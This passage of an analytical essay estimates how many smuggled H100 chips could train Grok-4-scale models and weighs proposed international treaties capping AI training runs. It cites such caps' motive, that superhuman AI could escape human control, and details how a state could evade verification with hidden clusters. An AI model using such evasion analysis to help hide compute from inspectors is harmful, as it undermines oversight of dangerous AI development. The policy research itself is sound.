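An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of this speed, the 660,000 chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Outside researchers estimate that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the leaked chips could train more than four such models in that time. The ends of Epoch AI's interval give a range of two to eleven models. The largest runs of 2026 may be several times bigger than Grok 4's.

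In practice the chips are scattered among many owners, and one run of that size needs about 145,000 of them working closely together. Those 145,000 would fill about 18,000 servers and draw about 235 megawatts, including cooling. Outsiders can often find and measure a data centre that large, as Epoch AI has done for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. For this aim, the size of the largest cluster matters more than the total number of smuggled chips, and only a government or a very big company could assemble 145,000 of them.

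### Proposals to halt or cap AI training

Some researchers want governments to forbid large training runs everywhere, because they fear that AI much more capable than humans could escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty to do this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and let the coalition monitor it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes a similar "pause button", with limits built into chips, a global register and production quotas. It notes that regulatory proposals often mention a ceiling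 of 10²⁵ operations.

| Run | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of the estimated leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 22% |
| Ceiling often proposed | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.4% |
| MIRI's cap | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.04% |

MIRI's cap could hold even if many chips were hidden in small, scattered clusters, because a cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But a single hidden cluster of 290 H100s could break it, and would fit in 37 servers. Malaysian customs seized 30 servers in October, so missing one slightly larger shipment could be enough.

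The cap of 10²⁴ operations is a five-hundredth of what Grok 4's training used, so breaking it wouldn't be a catastrophe in itself, and inspectors have a margin for error. That margin shrinks as researchers learn to get the same results with less computing. If the computing required falls by two-thirds each year, then in less than six years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what Grok 4's training did. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts keep revising the threshold, but a lower threshold would mean the treaty could tolerate fewer missing chips.

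A treaty would also begin with an incomplete inventory. China would have to declare its smuggled chips, and foreign inspectors would have little to check the declaration against. Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China could leave out the 145,000 needed for a model like Grok 4 without contradicting it.

A government that secretly supports evasion is a harder problem than a corrupt inspector. The honesty condition works by threatening officials with losing their jobs, but an official who hides a cluster on the government's orders can expect to be promoted. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. That convention did not provide for inspections, but MIRI's draft does, at short notice. If inspections fail, members could take protective action against the offender,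 up to disabling its chips or data centres.

The other members of a treaty would have to respond quickly. A state with 145,000 hidden H100s would need 100 days for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but one with 660,000 would need only 22. If the other members took a month to confirm a suspicion and agree on what to do, the state with 660,000 would already have finished. The number of chips that can safely go missing therefore depends on how fast the members can act.

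In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses by industry can change the competition between states. They expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them control over the rest. They would focus chip tracking on terrorists and small pariah states. Their objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against MIRI's treaty, because the treaty relies on a similar threat. The treaty would add agreed limits and inspections, so members would be less likely to attack a harmless data centre by mistake. But disabling a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war, and a state that expects the others not to attack may cheat.

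Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and Al Ramiah and colleagues say they don't assume it. Avellar and Grunewald argue that verification is useful even when someone can evade it, because it makes cheating more expensive, and that export controls are a chance to test methods a later treaty would need. Their argument is good for a restriction meant to slow a rival, where each missing chip does a little harm, but less convincing for a cap that someone could break with 290 chips.

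A treaty could still have an advantage over export controls, because China's government might help enforce it. That government has blocked some imports of Nvidia chips, but Thubron reports that it has also been pushing companies towards Chinese alternatives, so it may be protecting its own chipmakers rather than trying to limit the country's computing. If it came to believe that a large training run anywhere endangered China, it would have a much stronger reason to look for hidden clusters, and its police could search buildings that American inspectors can't enter. According to Caijing, the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which is still far short of counting each other's chips.
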